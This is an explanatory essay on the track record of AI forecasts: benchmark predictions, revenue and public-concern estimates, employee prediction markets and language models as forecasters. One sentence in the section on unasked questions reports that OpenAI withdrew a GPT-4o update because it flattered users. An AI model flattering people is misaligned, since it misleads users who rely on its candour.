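Even with numbers, nobody could have scored the most important forecast. Suppose the forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that a rival would release a comparable model within a year of a March launch, and 45 percent if OpenAI waited until September. Later events could count for or against the 60 percent, but the case for waiting rested on the 15-point difference, which nobody could check because the September launch never happened. A company could test such advice by randomizing the launch dates of many small features and comparing the results,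 but it is unlikely to do that with its most important model.

A separate evaluation concluded that GPT-4 would affect international stability mainly by raising demand for competing products in other countries. That forecast had no number or date either. OpenAI described its approach to forecasting acceleration as experimental.

### The record on capabilities

Forecasters badly underestimated language models at first. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest with forecasters at the company Hypermind. They predicted that the best score on MMLU would rise from 44 to 57 percent by June 2022, but it reached 68. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected about 13 percent and considered anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs, according to the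 blog Planned Obsolescence.

The next large test, a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, compared specialists with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that standard by then.

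Some more recent forecasts of capabilities also look too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of several hundred experts. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that by 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours on a test run by the research group METR.

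### Revenue and public concern

The best resolved forecasts of adoption and social effects come from an AI Digest survey that closed in January 2025 with 421 respondents (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). The respondents were enthusiasts who came mainly from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasters' median predictions with the results. The predictions were close or fairly close on four of five benchmarks. For example, the median prediction for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. The predictions about money and public opinion were much less accurate.

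Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who finished third in the survey and published a scorecard on Planned Obsolescence, also forecast the answer to the revenue question. So did users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. The table also includes a forecast from the 2022 tournament about a different new technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
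|---|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.9 |
| The same | $17 billion (Cotra) | $30.4 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.8 |
| The same | $20.6 billion (Metaculus) | $30.4 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.5 |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest survey) | 0.625% | Too high by a factor of 3.2 |
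| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) | 0.01 million tonnes | Too high by a factor of 32 |
| The same | 0.60 million tonnes (specialists) | 0.01 million tonnes | Too high by a factor of 60 |

Metaculus users may have forecast later than the others, when more of the year's news was available, so their smaller error does not prove they were more skilled.

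Part of the error on revenue came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' run rate was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the survey's figure by two or three. Tripling the December figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Anthropic's own base-case projection of its 2025 revenue was too low by a similar factor.

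The forecast of public concern, by contrast, was too high. Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems. The poll records only the problem each person considers most important, so someone can be very worried about AI and still answer "inflation". It is a poor measure of how people feel about AI products. Cotra, whose forecast was also too high, would have preferred a measure that tracked AI's rank among other issues.

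Forecasts of AI revenue have also been too high. The Situational Awareness essays (2024) predicted a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leo do*, an assessment written before April 2026, found a run rate of at most $60 billion and called this the clearest miss. One reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not so bad. Sacra estimated that Anthropic alone had reached about $65 billion by July.

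Cotra's median forecast for the three companies in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 60 percent chance of a result between $60 billion and $300 billion. Even if OpenAI and xAI had not grown since the end of 2025, Anthropic's $80 billion in October would have brought the total to about $101 billion. The median will therefore probably be too low again, but the outcome should fall well inside the range.

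#### How sure the forecasters were

Some respondents to the AI Digest survey also gave 80 percent intervals, ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of 684 intervals contained the answer, which is almost perfect calibration. The share was 73 percent for public concern and only 58 percent for revenue.

That looks like overconfidence about the world outside the laboratory, but two questions about society are too few to establish a general tendency. All 111 people who gave a range for revenue were predicting the same number, so one unusual year could make most of them wrong together. The benchmark figures also varied, from 70 percent on a cybersecurity test to 87 percent on a programming test. The revenue result is still a good reason to ask for wider ranges.

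#### Forecasting a developer's own risk ratings

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks its models pose. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

The Brier score measures the error of such forecasts. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Here the average is

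(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 percent every time. Three questions cannot show much about skill. Epoch AI attributes the large miss on weapons mainly to respondents underestimating how much models could help people with only basic training. Many argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but enough help for non-experts was sufficient to raise the rating.

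A fourth question, about models that persuade people, has no answer because OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025. Forecasts that use a developer's own ratings depend on the developer continuing to publish those ratings, just as deployment simulation depends on OpenAI measuring the same thing before and after a release.

### A moving baseline for work

LEAP has more questions about adoption than the earlier surveys did. One is about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI. The experts' median forecasts were 4 percent for 2025, 8 percent for 2027 and 18 percent for 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a play-money market on the same question. Members of the public expected 10 percent by 2030.

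The experts saw a starting figure of 2 percent. The economists who had produced it later revised their estimate for November 2024 to between 1.6 and 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1 percent. If that is right, AI use had already reached the experts' forecast for 2025 before the year began. Their 2030 forecast was a ninefold increase on the figure they saw but only a 4.4-fold increase on the revised one. Given the revised figure, an expert who expected ninefold growth should have answered 37 percent.

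This will make the forecasts hard to score fairly. If the share reaches 30 percent in 2030, the experts may have underestimated how fast AI would spread, or they may have judged the speed well but started from an inaccurate figure. Anyone scoring the forecasts will also have to choose a data source. A quarterly worker survey described by the FRED Blog shows the share of AI-assisted hours rising steadily, but such estimates depend on how people remember and report their work.

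Bettors on Manifold see a slightly less than 50 percent chance that the share will exceed 10 percent in 2027, so their median is a little above the experts' 8 percent. The market is small, and its users could see the LEAP forecasts before betting.

### Specialists and generalists

A developer that wants outside advice has to choose between AI specialists and skilled forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, subject specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that have resolved, which ranged from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. The specialists did better on four AI benchmarks, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 25 percent, compared with 10 percent from the superforecasters. On carbon capture, the one new technology in the table, the specialists were further off than the superforecasters.

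Specialists may expect faster progress in their own field, which would make their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon capture. Two cases are not enough to establish this. We might expect a developer's staff to share the tendency, but OpenAI's staff did not show it when they bet on ChatGPT.

Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A new chatbot has no trend to extend, so simple rules would do less well there, but people might not do any better.

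No comparable test exists yet for the adoption of AI. On LEAP, specialists and superforecasters mostly agree, though the specialists expect slightly more progress. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Over nine months, the specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters may be catching up with specialists who were right to begin with, or both groups may have reacted to the same news.

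*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected predictions from employees of AI companies, academic economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. These predictions will eventually allow a more direct comparison of insiders with outsiders.

### What nobody asked

The AI Digest survey had eleven questions: five on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk ratings, one on revenue and one on public concern. During the year it covered, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and later faced protests when it removed the model. Respondents could have answered every question correctly without predicting either event.

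Forecasts made before ChatGPT had the same gap. In mid-2022 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, such as writing an essay for a high school history class. They expected this to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. Even a correct answer would not have been a forecast that millions of students would use AI to write their essays, because the question was only about when AI would be able to write one.

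People who write forecasting questions have good reasons to prefer benchmarks, which have a published score, a history and an answer nobody has to argue about. Questions about reception tend to be vague. In Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026*, bettors gave a 62 percent chance that the mainstream view of AI would shift from expecting the hype to blow over to accepting AI as the next big thing, but someone will have to decide what the mainstream view is. A poll can settle the question about attachment from LEAP, which asked experts how many adults will say they use AI at least daily for companionship, emotional support or similar purposes. The median expert expected the share to rise from 6 percent to 15 percent by 2030.

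Vague questions also allow generous grading. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the coming year and later grades them itself. Its *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One partial hit was a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition had become a campaign issue, but its effect on the results was still unknown when the report graded the prediction. The 48 percent hit rate does not measure calibration, because a forecaster can raise it by making safer predictions.

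Outsiders also can't write a question about a product they have never heard of. OpenAI's staff asked almost exactly the right question about ChatGPT in their betting pool, but only insiders could have asked it.

### Prediction markets for employees

Some companies run permanent markets for bets of this kind, called prediction markets. Employees buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30 percent. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes up the price.

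In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied employee markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials. At all three firms, the markets improved on the forecasts of the company's own experts, cutting the mean squared error by up to 25 percent, even though few people traded, the rewards were small and employees might have wanted to please their managers. A 25 percent cut in mean squared error reduces the typical error by about 13 percent, which is useful but too small to correct a forecast of 100,000 users when the actual number is a million.

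The clearest bias was at Google, where market prices overstated the chance of outcomes that were good for the company. The biases generally shrank over time. More experienced and more successful traders tended to bet against them, while less skilled traders left the market. If a company set up a market only a month before its biggest launch, the biases would have little time to shrink.

OpenAI's staff erred towards pessimism, so employees are evidently not always optimistic about their employer. A market might have given staff with higher forecasts more reason to share them. The colleague whose Slack message suggested a million users risked being called wildly optimistic, but could have turned $100 into $5,000 if $1 contracts on that outcome had traded at 2 cents.

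A market mostly removes errors that differ from person to person. If every forecast contains a shared error with a typical size of 3 and a personal error with a typical size of 4, one forecaster's typical error is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Averaging 100 forecasters reduces it only to √(3² + 4²/100), or about 3.03, because the shared error remains after the personal errors nearly cancel out. If OpenAI's staff undervalued ChatGPT because they had all grown used to GPT-4, adding more traders from the company would have left most of the mistake in place. People who had never seen GPT-4 would have helped more, but OpenAI would have had to tell them about an unannounced product.

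### Language models as forecasters

A developer could avoid that difficulty by asking its own AI, which can read confidential plans without leaking them to rivals. People disagree about whether the advice would be any good. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored AI systems in all four of Metaculus' quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the gap in one could have been due to chance. The professionals were still ahead in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

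Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* takes the opposite view, based partly on people who said their systems had made large profits on prediction markets and in the stock market. The essay concedes that one such result could be luck. People whose systems lost money also have less reason to talk about it. Some research papers also report that language models match superforecasters, but the tests often use events that have already happened, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Any current model, for example, would have learned how many people used ChatGPT in its first week.

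Most questions in these contests are also unlike questions about a product launch. One asked for the average price of petrol in the United States in April 2026, which usually varies much less from year to year than the effects of a launch can.

#### Growth that may stop

In *Is Capability a Liability*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested language models on the harder case of rapid growth that may suddenly break off. They generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially and then fell after an intervention. The models saw 60 steps of the rising phase, as plain numbers, and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general ability and forecast quality. When growth was linear before the break, more capable models did better, and the correlation was +0.61.

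The researchers found the same pattern in records of COVID-19, house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation. They had picked those cases because the trend broke, which puts any method that extends trends at a disadvantage. American measles records from 1928 to 1962 are a better test, because they include every season with enough data. More capable models gave better forecasts two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64 between capability and accuracy. At twenty weeks the correlation was −0.41, meaning more capable models tended to do worse, though the margin of error runs from −0.69 to nearly zero.

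More capable models did worse because they detected the growth and raised their high estimates to follow it, while their low estimates hardly moved. Larger size and the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant both made the problem worse. In Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the extra training made errors at least ten times as large on 41 percent of the broken epidemics for the medium model and on 63 percent for the largest.

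Yes-or-no questions can hide the problem completely. Take a new app that ends its first year with 500,000 users, and two forecasts made at its launch:

| | Cautious forecast | Bold forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 500,000 users | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of something bigger | 50% chance of 3 million | 40% chance of 50 million |
| Brier score for "more than 1 million users?" | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Score for the whole range | 0.6 | 7.9 |

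Lower is better in both rows of scores. The bold forecast wins on the yes-or-no question, because it gave a smaller chance to passing a million. The last row uses the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect asks the same question at every possible threshold and adds up the Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast chance that the result will be z or less, y is the actual result, and the term in square brackets is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. In this example, with users in millions, the score is the squared chance of the bigger outcome multiplied by that outcome's distance from the actual result. The cautious forecast scores 0.5² × 2.5 and the bold one scores 0.4² × 49.5, which is about 13 times worse.

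In the researchers' own benchmark, which uses a strategy game, more capable models likewise scored better on yes-or-no questions but worse when forecasting full ranges at long horizons. Merrill and colleagues note that most existing tests of AI forecasters use only yes-or-no or threshold questions, so a developer who relies on published forecasting scores could pick the wrong model for predicting a release's effects.

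Telling the models what the numbers described helped in some cases. When given the country and starting date, more capable models became better at forecasting COVID-19. This information made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models nearly always recognised the crisis when asked. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

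How much this matters for AI products depends on how often their growth departs from its early trend. A model that extended the early curve would have been badly wrong about Sora but would have done well on OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which human forecasters underestimated.
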